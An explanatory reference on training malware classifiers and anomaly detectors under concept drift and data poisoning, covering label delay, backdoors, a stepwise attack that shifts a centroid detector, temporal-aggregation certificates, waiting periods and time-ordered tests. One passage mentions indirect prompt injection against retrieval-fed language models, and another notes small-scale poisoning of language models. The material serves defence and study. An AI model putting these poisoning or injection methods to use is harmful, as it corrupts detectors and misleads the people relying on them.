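# Vetted data or current data: how to train security models when threats change and new data may be hostile

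## Why security models need new data and why new data may be hostile

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Security companies use it to recognise malicious software (malware), spam and network intrusions, and analysts ask language models, which learn from text, about software vulnerabilities. Each of these models learns from examples gathered up to a certain date. Attackers keep changing their methods after that date, so a model that isn't updated becomes outdated. Updating it means training on new data, some of which attackers have written, uploaded or labelled.

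Operators of a security model can train it only on a curated dataset, a fixed collection of examples whose origin and labels someone has checked, or they can also train it on new data as it arrives, before anyone has had time to check much of it. A malware classifier illustrates most of the consequences of this choice.

### How a classifier learns, and from what

A malware classifier gives each file a score, which is high if the file resembles known malware. To build one, engineers collect files labeled malicious or benign (harmless), turn each file into a list of numbers, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal parameters until its scores agree with the labels. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses that this process cannot distinguish desirable patterns from undesirable ones, so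 it picks up whatever is in the data.

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a public collection of 3.2 million files and trained classifiers on it. They described each file with up to 2,568 numbers covering its size, the frequency of each byte value, telltale strings, header fields and details of any digital signature. A standard program then built hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. On files from the twelve weeks after the training period, the resulting classifier caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. That is a respectable baseline, though many detection tasks require a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

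Large security companies get files from their customers' machines, from exchange agreements with one another and from commercial feeds. Many files also come through VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where anyone can upload a file and see the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal says it receives more than two million files a day. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results also go to the companies that make the engines, which use them to improve their systems. A stranger's upload can therefore influence many companies' products.

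Labels are harder to get than files. Human analysts cannot keep pace with new malware, so every team has a labelling budget, the number of new examples its analysts can check in a given period. The team relies on the engines to label the rest. *Maat* (2020), a study of how researchers interpret VirusTotal reports, points out that VirusTotal does not itself declare a file malicious or benign, so users have to choose a rule for combining the engines' verdicts. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers. Fifty of them counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, and fifteen required five engines or more.

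The verdicts also change over time. Zhu and colleagues had 14,423 newly uploaded files scanned daily for more than a year and found that engines often changed their verdicts, with over half of the changes reversing the next day. Yet 104 of the 115 papers had used one snapshot. The few researchers who waited did so for between ten days and more than two years, but Zhu and colleagues found no point at which most engines' individual verdicts could be relied on to have settled. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection that tracks such changes in Android malware, also describes samples switching from malicious to benign and vice versa.

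This causes label delay, the time between first seeing an example and having a reliable judgement of whether it is malicious. Suppose someone first uploads a file on 1 March. Under Joyce and colleagues' procedure, the engines' verdicts are collected within a day and again at least 90 days later, at the end of May or after. The file counts as malicious if five or more engines without known ties to one another detect it, and as benign if no engine detects it on a scan at least 30 days after the upload. Joyce and colleagues discarded files in between. They also found 6,315 malicious files that every engine had missed at first. A team using the first day's verdicts would have trained its model to treat these files as benign.

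### Drift, evasion and poisoning

A classifier can make errors because the world has changed or because someone has interfered before or after training. The poisoning terms below follow the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), in which "availability" poisoning means poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance.

| Term | What happens | With the malware classifier |
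|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The data a model meets, or what counts as malicious, changes over time, so that what the model learned stops holding | Criminals adopt a new programming language, and their files no longer share the features of last year's malware |
| Evasion | An attacker disguises an input so that an already trained model misjudges it; the training data stay as they were | An attacker appends text typical of harmless programs to a piece of malware, and its score drops |
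| Data poisoning for general damage | An attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model gets worse across the board | Attackers upload thousands of malicious files stuffed with code from office software; the retrained model blocks office software, and users switch it off |
| Targeted data poisoning | An attacker does the same to cause errors on a few chosen inputs | The retrained model lets one spying tool through and otherwise works as before |
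| Backdoor | Poisoned data teach the model a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker | Any file with a certain odd value in its header passes as benign |

Malware can change without causing drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses "malware evolution" for the changes and "concept drift" for their effect on a model's performance, so a new version of an old virus that the classifier still catches is evolution but not drift. Evasion and drift are harder to separate. If a disguise works and other criminals copy it, next year's malware looks different, and the disguised files end up in next year's training data.

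A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other attacks do, because the attacker must put the chosen pattern into the training data first and into the malware afterwards. Clean-label poisoning is a method that can serve any of the poisoning aims in the table. The poisoned examples carry correct labels, so checking labels does not reveal them. NIST considers this a realistic threat for malware detection in particular, because attackers can submit files to a shared platform, and antivirus engines or other outside methods then label them.

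### A harmless program that resembles malware

Suppose a small firm releases a backup tool that encrypts thousands of files within minutes, as ransomware does before demanding payment. The firm has also scrambled the tool's code to deter copying. The classifier flags the tool, and customers complain.

Such mistakes are easy to produce. Zhu and colleagues made 80 harmless but suspicious-looking files by running a sorting program and a text editor through the same scrambling tools they had used on real ransomware. When the test included those files, even a vote among nine reputable engines could hardly get more than 90% of its alarms right without missing half of the malware. The test was small and all its malware came from four ransomware programs, so the exact figures may not apply to other files, though the difficulty probably does.

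The sensible response to the backup tool is to add it to the training data as benign, but Lohn describes an attack that begins with a similar file. The attacker first distributes harmless code that resembles a piece of malware, so that the antivirus model learns to treat code with those characteristics as safe, and then releases the malware. On the day of upload, the firm's tool and the attacker's decoy may look alike for training purposes, since both are harmless and neither resembles earlier benign files. A drift detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that people can reject them, review them or retrain, would flag both files, and an analyst who ran them in isolation would clear both. The files differ in who made them and what that person does next, but they may contain no evidence of either.

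### What "curated" guarantees

Whether curation protects against decoys depends on what the curator checked. A file can have a known origin, a correct label or no trace of manipulation without having the other two.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who changed it. A file that comes straight from a well-known publisher may still have a wrong label because the engines misjudged it, while an anonymous upload may be exactly what it seems. Label checks can also fail because engines don't always judge files independently. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts rise and fall together, so five matching votes can amount to a single judgment. The rule in *EMBER2024* about known ties between engines guards against only part of this problem. Label checks also miss decoys, because their labels are correct.

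*EMBER2024* is careful about labels but provides little information about authorship. Each file comes with a fingerprint and the date of its first upload, neither of which identifies who wrote it. If an attacker had uploaded a decoy in January 2024 and no engine had flagged it on the later scan, it would have been correctly labeled benign. Joyce and colleagues did drop near-duplicates within each week, which would have made it harder to flood the collection with close copies. But they also discarded unclear files, which left fewer of the borderline cases, such as the backup tool, that a classifier most needs to get right.

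NIST recommends that owners protect a cleaned dataset with provenance records and proofs of integrity. These proofs can show that nobody has altered the dataset since its release, but not that it was free of poisoned data when it was released.

### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a CSET brief, argued that the need for new data and the risk that it is hostile are both inherent to security. He reasoned that attackers can probe a deployed model repeatedly and learn from one another's successes, so with enough attempts they will probably evade even an accurate one. Attackers also, "by definition, shape the data" used to train detectors, since a record of malicious behaviour is a record of what attackers did. He added that descriptions of normal network activity or of common malware soon go out of date. He concluded that defences deployed at scale may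 have to learn constantly from new data while in use, and that they must "adapt to adversary behavior without maladapting to adversary deceptions" while attackers try to corrupt the process.

Attackers shape the data that security models train on, though not necessarily to corrupt those models. A thief who writes malware to steal passwords affects next year's training data but may have no interest in anyone's model. A poisoner has to expect that a file will enter a training set and want the effect it will have on the model. NIST regards such attacks as difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process, but it also lists documented cases, including altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal. Hoffman describes VirusTotal as a dataset "collectively curated" by antivirus vendors and warns that an attacker could use it to mistrain their products. He shows that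 attackers have this opportunity, but evidence is needed to establish how often they use it.

Security models age, which is a reason to update them but doesn't determine how often. A new version every quarter, trained on checked files, may keep up with malware that changes over months, but not with malware that changes over days. Hoffman writes only that continual learning "may" be necessary. He also reports that vendors see little threat in attacks on their models because they use them in limited roles, alongside other tools that, for example, run suspicious files in an isolated environment, so a file that gets past the model may still be caught.

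The brief also makes a broader claim about evasion, that making a model more robust makes it less accurate. The argument about adaptation does not depend on this claim. A model becomes accurate by using every pattern that helps, including fragile ones. In a case Hoffman recounts, researchers discovered that a commercial antivirus engine strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files, and that attaching those sequences to malware was enough to get it past the engine. Engineers can train a model to ignore such cues, but it then loses evidence that was useful on ordinary files. Because this tradeoff lies in which patterns the model uses, it would exist even for a model trained once on flawless data. Deciding whether to add last week's uploads to the training set is a separate problem of which examples to trust. Hoffman adds that researchers are still learning how the tradeoff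 works in security.

### From a frozen model to a live feed

Attackers cannot poison a frozen model through later data, because the model does not change after release. But any poison already in its training set remains, and attackers can probe the same model for as long as it is in use. It also becomes less accurate as threats change, and researchers have used time-ordered tests to measure how quickly this happens.

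Under scheduled retraining on vetted data, the owner collects files, waits for their labels to settle, checks as many as the labelling budget allows and trains a new version every month or quarter. Some owners may also wait a set period between collecting data and training on it, so that bad data can come to light first. With a 90-day wait and a new version each quarter, the newest file used to train the current model is between three and six months old. Owners can also retrain when they see signs of drift instead of on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* covers this approach.

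Continual learning updates a model incrementally on new data instead of training it again from the start. Running it on a live stream of files produces the most current model but leaves the least time for vetting. Reliable labels arrive too late for this, so *ADAPT* (2025) uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels for new files. If the model confidently mislabels a file, training on that label can reinforce the mistake. When many customers contribute to a model, the risk also spreads between them. Hoffman gives the example of a central intrusion detector that learns from models on clients' networks and sends updates back to them. An attacker who breaks into one network can then corrupt the model that protects the others.

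A language model can also stay fixed and read new documents. Its training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cut-off, so it has learned nothing about a vulnerability disclosed this morning. With retrieval, a search program finds the notice about that vulnerability and adds it to the user's question, without retraining the model. A malware classifier cannot read notices, but antivirus makers do something similar when they leave the classifier unchanged and add signatures, which are patterns that match known malware, to a separate list. A bad entry in a document store or signature list is also easier to undo than a bad training example, because the owner can delete it without retraining anything. The documents may still be hostile, since attackers who can write a page that the model will read can include false statements or instructions for the model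 to follow. NIST calls the use of such instructions indirect prompt injection and counts it among the main classes of attack on generative systems.

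## What theory says about learning from data that changes and is under attack

A team that retrains a malware classifier has to decide how far back its training data should go. Theorists have mostly treated drift and attack as separate problems, and their answers conflict. Drift gives the team a reason to discard old data quickly, but the team also has reason to keep it if an attacker can add new data.

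### How much history to keep

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a learner that receives random examples while the correct rule for labelling them slowly changes. For two simple families of rules, straight boundaries and boxes, they proved that no algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power, can keep its error rate at e if the correct rule changes by more than a constant times e²/d per example. Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex the available rules are, equal to the largest number of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. Halving the error rate therefore reduces the limit on drift to a quarter.

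Their analysis assumes that at every moment some available rule classifies every example correctly. Malware classifiers have no such rule, since a harmless backup tool and a piece of ransomware can look the same to them. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, do without this assumption. They trace the error of a learner that trains on its latest n examples to two causes. If n is small, chance differences between the sample and the population mislead the learner, which costs about √(d/n). If n is large, the oldest examples come from a time when the data were different. Let D be the most that the distribution can change between one example and the next. Drift then costs about nD. Leaving out constant factors:

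error ≈ √(d/n) + nD

A longer window reduces √(d/n) and increases nD, so the best length lies where a small change in n makes no difference to the sum. The slope of the sum is −½√d · n^(−3/2) + D. Setting it to zero gives n^(3/2) = √d/(2D), and so

n = (d/(4D²))^(1/3).

If d = 10 and the distribution changes by at most one part in a million per example (D = 0.000001), the best window is about 13,600 examples, and the error is about 4%.

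| Examples kept | Error from too few examples | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 13,600 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

These percentages leave out the constants, so they are not predictions about any real classifier, but the proportions are informative. If drift becomes eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length, about 3,400 examples, and the error doubles. Mazzetto and Upfal credit a line of research that includes 1996 and 1997 papers by Barve and Long and ends with a 1998 result by Long, which puts the achievable error at the order of (dD)^(1/3). That rate is tight, so no method can avoid this growth in error.

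The formula also shows how much error the delay from vetting adds. If the newest checked example is L examples old, the whole window lies L steps further in the past, and the error grows by about LD. For a team that receives 500 files a day, with D as above, the best window covers about 27 days, and each day spent checking adds about 0.05 percentage points of error.

The older methods needed D in advance, but nobody who runs a malware classifier knows it. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid this requirement with a procedure that starts from the single latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r and finds the candidate rule on which the two samples differ most. If chance could explain the difference, the window doubles again. Otherwise the procedure stops at r, because the distribution must have changed noticeably within the longer window.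 Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee that any window length offers. The proof requires independent examples, and for some families of rules the comparison is hard to compute. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) addresses the narrower task of learning how often each of a set of outcomes occurs. Its method also adapts to the data and estimates the statistical error from them.

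### Errors that more data cannot remove

All of these guarantees concern the distribution that currently generates the examples. If attackers write some of those examples, the distribution includes them, so a learner that tracks it well also learns what the attackers added.

Attackers can also exploit the way a system adapts. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that false data can make a system adapt when it should not, by imitating drift, or can slow its adaptation to a real change. They argue that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish real drift from staged drift. A window that adjusts its own length has the same weakness. A burst of unusual files could make the procedure stop early and discard months of legitimate data, which would increase the attacker's share of what remains.

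That share matters because, if an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, some error remains however much data the learner collects. This is a basic result in robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data. Suppose that attackers forged 5% of the files in a collection labelled benign, that nobody knows which ones, and that 10% of all the files in the collection use a certain packing tool. If every forged file uses the tool, then 5 of every 95 honest files use it, or 5.3%. If no forged file uses it, then 10 of every 95 honest files do, or 10.5%. Both cases produce the same collection. A collection a hundred times larger would give a more precise estimate of the 10%, but the share among honest files could still be anywhere between 5.3% and 10.5%.

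The width of that gap depends on the attacker's share, which Kloft and Laskov, discussed below, write as v. Two honest populations can be confused only if they differ by at most v/(1−v), which is 5.3 percentage points for a share of 5%. Knowledge from outside the collection can narrow the gap. For example, if the team checks the origin of a random sample of the files, it may learn which files are forged and so be able to tell the two cases apart.

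An attacker who can send only a fixed number of files is easier to handle, because a longer window dilutes them. In the example above, 500 poisoned files would make up 3.7% of the 13,600-file window. If the damage equals their share, again ignoring constants, the best window roughly doubles to 27,600 files. The longer window brings more drift, but it dilutes the poisoned files enough to cut the total error from nearly 8% to 6.5%. Dilution doesn't work against every attack, though. Some experiments on language models have found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough, whatever the size of the training set.

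### How far an attacker can shift an anomaly detector

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what an attacker can achieve against one simple detector that keeps learning. The detector represents each request to a web server as a point and averages past requests to find a centre. It accepts any request within a fixed radius of the centre and raises an alarm for any other. Accepted requests enter the average, so the centre follows changes in normal traffic.

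The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit, a request that takes advantage of a flaw in the server. The exploit lies outside the radius, so sending it immediately would cause an alarm. The attacker first sends harmless requests that lie just inside the radius, in the direction of the exploit. Each one pulls the centre slightly towards the exploit, so the next can lie a little further out. Eventually the exploit falls within the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the method and all of the training data but can only add requests, not alter or delete any. Other researchers have poisoned a network traffic detector in similarly gradual steps.

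How fast the attack works depends on the detector's memory. Let n be the number of requests in the average at the start and i the number the attacker has sent. If the detector never discards anything, the centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, because each new request counts for less in a growing average. If the detector keeps only n requests, the centre moves by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 requests against unlimited memory and 3,000 against the fixed window. The fixed window that drift theory recommends therefore also reduces the number of requests the attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov note that a detector with unlimited memory can hardly adapt, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

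Unlimited memory would have helped little against the exploits tested, because they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and over such short distances the logarithmic and linear bounds are almost the same. The experiments used web traffic recorded over ten days at a German research institute and 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. In a test with a window of 250 requests, the attacker needed to replace between 2% and 35% of them.

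These results assume that every new request comes from the attacker. On a busy server most requests are honest, and each honest request pulls the centre back towards its starting point. If the attacker's share of new requests is v, the push outwards is proportional to v and the pull back is proportional to (1−v) times the distance already gained. The two balance when the centre has moved v/(1−v) radii, which is the furthest the attacker can move it on average, however long the attack lasts. For a 5% share, this limit is about 0.053 radii.

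If the attacker sends more than a critical share of the requests, x/(1+x), the centre therefore eventually moves far enough for the detector to accept an exploit that lies x radii outside the boundary. With a smaller share, the attack fails however long it lasts. The critical shares for the 20 exploits ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulations closely matched the theory, and an exploit with a critical share of 15.2% got through when the attacker sent 16% of the requests but failed at 14%.

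As the centre moves, the detector may begin to reject honest requests, so those requests do less to pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator stop the updates and restore a safe earlier version if the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With this limit set at 0.5%, an attacker who sends 5% of the requests can shift the centre by at most 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, so that the operator can estimate the false alarm rate before the detector learns from them.

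The cap depends on the average of honest traffic staying where it was at the start. If honest traffic drifts towards the exploit, honest requests no longer pull the centre back to a safe place. The cap also depends on the attacker's share of the accepted data, so the operator has to limit that share, which is difficult on a service where one person can open many accounts. A small website with little honest traffic is more exposed than a large one.

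### Limiting when an attack happens instead of how much data it adds

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures an attack by its timing rather than by the number of poisoned examples, because attackers can often add more data with little effort. An attack's earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. An attacker who uploads poisoned files throughout the last week of collection has an earliness and a duration of one week, whether they upload ten files or a million.

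This approach requires that attackers cannot backdate a file, though they may choose when to upload it. The first-upload dates in the *EMBER2024* malware collection plausibly meet this condition, because the service that receives a file records the date. A creation date stored inside the file would not, because the file's author can set it to anything.

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model for each period, say each month, and takes a majority vote of the latest k models. Each model can train on one month of data or on several. The team has to train only one new model a month, because it keeps the earlier ones.

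Suppose that 24 models, each trained on a different month of data, classify a file. Twenty vote malicious and four, all older models, vote benign. An attack that began within the last six months can have affected only the six newest models. The 18 older models split 14 to 4, so even if the attacker controls all six newer ones, the vote is at worst 14 to 10 and the file is still classified as malicious. This calculation is the certificate. It requires no knowledge of the attack and no limit on the number of poisoned files, and anyone who has the votes can repeat it for any file.

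The duration of an attack matters in a similar way, except that the affected models can be anywhere in the sequence. If each model trains on several months of data, one poisoned month affects several models. With three months per model, a two-month attack can affect four models. Training each model on more months of data therefore weakens the protection against short attacks.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 dated news headlines from 2012 to 2017, classifying each headline by its section of the website. They calculated certificates on data they assumed to be clean, and did not carry out attacks. With 24 monthly models, the certificates covered a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54% of a single model trained on the latest month.

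The headlines also show the tradeoff in window length. For world news, a model trained on the latest month classified 59% of headlines correctly, against 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months. For travel, the one-month model classified 52% correctly and the twelve-month model 62%. A malware classifier may face the same difficulty, since some malware families may change monthly while others hardly change, and no single window suits them all.

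A certificate guarantees that an attack within the stated limits did not change the verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. Even if all 24 models agree, the certificate cannot cover an attack that began more than 12 months ago.

The certificate also has a drawback for security models, because it applies to every change in recent data, including legitimate ones. If a new kind of malware appears and all the older models classify it as benign, the newest models cannot outvote them for about a year, however good their training data are. A team could shorten the delay by using fewer models or shorter periods, but this would reduce the protection proportionally. It could also add new malware to a separate signature list that doesn't depend on the vote.

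### How long to wait before training

A waiting period is a simpler defence based on time. If a team never trains on files less than w days old, an attack that began within the last w days cannot have affected the current model, and people have had w days to find older poison. The following model of this choice is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose that each day of waiting costs c percentage points of accuracy because the model becomes staler. Suppose that poison would cost p points if the team trained on new data at once, and that people discover and remove it at a steady rate, with an average time to discovery of T days. After w days a fraction exp(−w/T) of the damage remains. The total loss is

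loss = cw + p · exp(−w/T).

Waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as it removes more poisoning damage than it adds in staleness. The two are equal when (p/T) · exp(−w/T) = c, which gives a best wait of

w = T · ln(p/(cT))

if p is greater than cT. Otherwise the best wait is zero, because even the first day costs more than it saves.

For the 500-file team above, c = 0.05 points a day. If p = 2 points and T = 10 days, the best wait is about 14 days, which reduces the loss from 2.0 points to about 1.2.

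| Wait | Loss from staleness | Remaining loss from poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 days | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| 14 days | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| 30 days | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 90 days | 4.50 | 0.00 | 4.50 |

Here, waiting 90 days is worse than not waiting. With these values of c and p, a wait of more than 15 days is never worthwhile, however long people take to find poison. If they need 50 days on average, cT is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points at stake, so the team should train at once.

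Waiting cannot remove poison that nobody discovers. Suppose such poison causes half of the damage, for instance through correctly labelled decoys that pass every check. One point of loss then remains however long the team waits. The best wait falls to about 7 days, and the total loss is about 1.85 points, only slightly better than the 2.0 points without waiting. If undiscovered poison causes at least three quarters of the damage, the best wait is zero. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how much poison is found during the wait. A team that stores files for two weeks without checking them gains nothing unless someone else, such as an antivirus company, finds the poison.

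The model leaves out label delay, which is another reason to wait. It also treats staleness as a steady daily loss, although a sudden wave of new malware can make a single day's delay especially harmful. Finally, it assumes that attackers do not respond, but an attacker who knows the waiting period can plant files earlier and make them harder to find.

### Why average error reveals little about backdoors

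The window formula and the waiting-period model both measure success by average error, which a backdoor can leave unchanged. In the earlier example, a backdoor lets any file with a certain odd header value pass as benign. If that value appears in one ordinary file in 100,000, the backdoor can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the average error, too little for any routine test to detect. But the attacker can put the value into every piece of malware they send, and the model will miss all of it. An estimate of p based on average accuracy would be close to zero, so the waiting-period formula would give a wait of zero.

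Kloft and Laskov (2010), in their preprint, gave the general reason, which is that security concerns "events that do not just happen on average but rather only potentially may happen". Their bound avoids the problem because it describes how far an attacker can move the detector towards one chosen exploit, but it applies only to a detector that compares requests with an average. Wang and Feizi's certificate also concerns one input at a time, so it can cover a file that carries a backdoor pattern. It works with any training procedure that always produces the same model from the same data, but only against attackers who began recently or stopped soon after starting.

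## Time-ordered tests of how quickly unchanged detectors lose accuracy

The window-length formula in the previous section needs a rate of drift, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers measure the effects of drift afterwards with time-ordered tests. They train a detector on files that appeared before a certain date, leave it unchanged, and record how well it classifies files from each later month.

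*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets three rules for time-ordered tests. Every training file must be older than every test file. The harmless and malicious files in a test period must both date from that period, because otherwise a detector could succeed by telling old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must be about what the detector would meet in use. For Android apps, the paper uses 10%, a rough average of estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

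The share of malware in a test affects the F1 score, the usual measure of a detector's performance. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious, and flags 80, of which 60 are malicious. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 75%. Its recall, the share of malware it catches, is 60%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. If all but 11 of the harmless apps were removed, malware would make up 90% of the test, the false alarms would almost vanish, and the same detector would score 0.75. A program that flagged every app in that smaller test would score 0.95.

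### How random splits inflate results

Many published scores come instead from shuffling all the files, training on nine tenths of them, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every file has been tested. Shuffling puts close relatives of the test malware into the training set, including some that appeared later, so the detector is seldom tested on anything new.

Pendlebury and colleagues compared the two procedures on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They used two well-known detectors: Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which models how parts of an app call one another. With shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, Drebin scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

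An unrealistically high share of malware can hide this loss completely. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 in a time-ordered test, about as well as the program that flags everything. The same two detectors scored 0.45 and 0.30 when tested with 10% malware.

### Area under time

To compare detectors that age differently, Pendlebury and colleagues defined a measure called area under time. If f₁ to f_N are a detector's scores in N successive months, then

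area under time = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 over four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, and the mean of those averages, the area under time, is 0.68. A detector that scores 0.68 every month has the same area under time, but a team that retrains every two months would prefer the first detector because the team would replace it before its worst months.

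The length of the test can also change which detector looks better. Over two years, a deep-learning detector that used Drebin's features had an area under time of 0.64, compared with Drebin's 0.58. The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the collection to 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018. Over four years, the deep-learning detector's lead disappeared.

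| Tested on | Drebin | Deep-learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The single-year and four-year figures are areas under time, calculated from monthly F1 scores. Most of the early errors were missed malware. In the first two years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.85 but its recall only 0.49, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have noticed little at first.

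### Decay comes in steps

The decline was uneven from quarter to quarter, which the yearly averages don't show. Drebin's area under time stayed between 0.74 and 0.75 in the first three quarters of 2015, then fell to 0.62 in the fourth quarter and 0.50 in the first quarter of 2016. It later recovered three times, to 0.57 in the third quarter of 2016, 0.46 in the third quarter of 2017 and 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, before falling to 0.14 in the last quarter of the test.

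Windows detectors have shown a similar pattern on BODMAS, a collection of dated Windows files published in 2021. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a standard set of decision trees on files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on files from each of the next twelve months. They used the 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless files for which they could obtain behaviour reports. The F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, mostly in the last few months.

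Saul and colleagues also measured miss rates separately for malware families (groups of related programs) that were in the training data and for families that were not. Combining these rates with the share of new families shows where the loss came from.

| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malware from new families | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Misses among new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
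| Misses among known families | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Misses among all malware | 5.2% | 17.1% |

New families were harder to recognise in both months, but known families caused about three quarters of the misses in September 2020. A team that watched only for new families would have overlooked most of those misses. Known families still made up 85% of the malware, and they had changed. Their miss rate stayed below 5% until June, then jumped to 11% in July.

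The performance of other detectors has fallen faster. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Chen, Ding and Wagner in which a malware detector's performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months. The detection rate given earlier for the newer EMBER2024 classifier is a single average over twelve weeks, so it is little help in predicting how quickly that classifier's performance will fall.

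These results complicate the choice of a waiting period. The illustration in the previous section assumed that every day of waiting reduces accuracy by the same amount. With Drebin, a three-month delay would probably have reduced F1 very little for most of 2015, but by more than ten points around the end of that year. A team therefore cannot use a long-run average to predict how much accuracy it will lose during its next delay.

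### How much retraining recovers

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested what happens when analysts label the apps from each month that the detector is least certain about and add them to the training data. The table gives the area under time for 2015 and 2016.

| Share labelled each month | Apps labelled in two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
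| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the gain from labelling all of them, and labelling 5% gave about 85%. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can manually label 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling 709 apps takes about nine days' work, spread over two years. Drift is therefore a weak argument for training on every new file unchecked, at least when the new files resemble these, because a small, carefully checked sample recovers much of the accuracy. Drebin still scores well below its result on shuffled data, however.

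In another test, the detector set aside apps it was uncertain about instead of judging them. Drebin's score rose to 0.72 without any new labels, partly because the hardest apps no longer counted toward it. But more than 10,000 apps were quarantined, and someone would have to examine them.

Retraining on a small random sample also helped with Windows files. When Saul and colleagues retrained their decision trees each month with a random 1% of the previous month's files, average recall over the year rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and the false alarm rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%.

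### Retraining on a schedule or on signs of drift

If accuracy falls in steps, a team could save work by retraining only when its data change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, from August 2026, reports 400 experiments comparing models never retrained, models retrained on every new batch of files, and models retrained only when a drift detector found that a batch differed from earlier ones.

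One study took the five largest families in KronoDroid, a collection of Android malware, and formed 20 ordered pairs. In each pair, one family changed over time and the other served as a fixed comparison. The study sorted the changing family's files by date and split them into batches of 50. To learn to tell the two families apart, each model trained on the first 30 files of a batch and 30 files from the comparison family. It was then tested on the batch's remaining 20 files and another 20 from the comparison family. Using four types of model on each pair gave 80 experiments without retraining, 80 with constant retraining and 240 with three drift detectors.

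The best type of model averaged 84.2% accuracy without retraining, while even the worst type averaged 93.3% with constant retraining. The next table gives the results for a small neural network, the best type under constant retraining. The last column converts the reported percentage savings into approximate numbers for a family with 100 batches. The drift-detector rows use settings that balance accuracy against savings.

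| When the model is retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings saved | Retrainings per 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all | 0 |
| On every batch | 96.7% | none | 99 |
| When more or fewer files fall outside a boundary drawn around an earlier batch (one-class support vector machine) | 94.9% | 65% | 35 |
| When clusters of files become more or less distinct (mini-batch k-means) | 94.8% | 58% | 41 |
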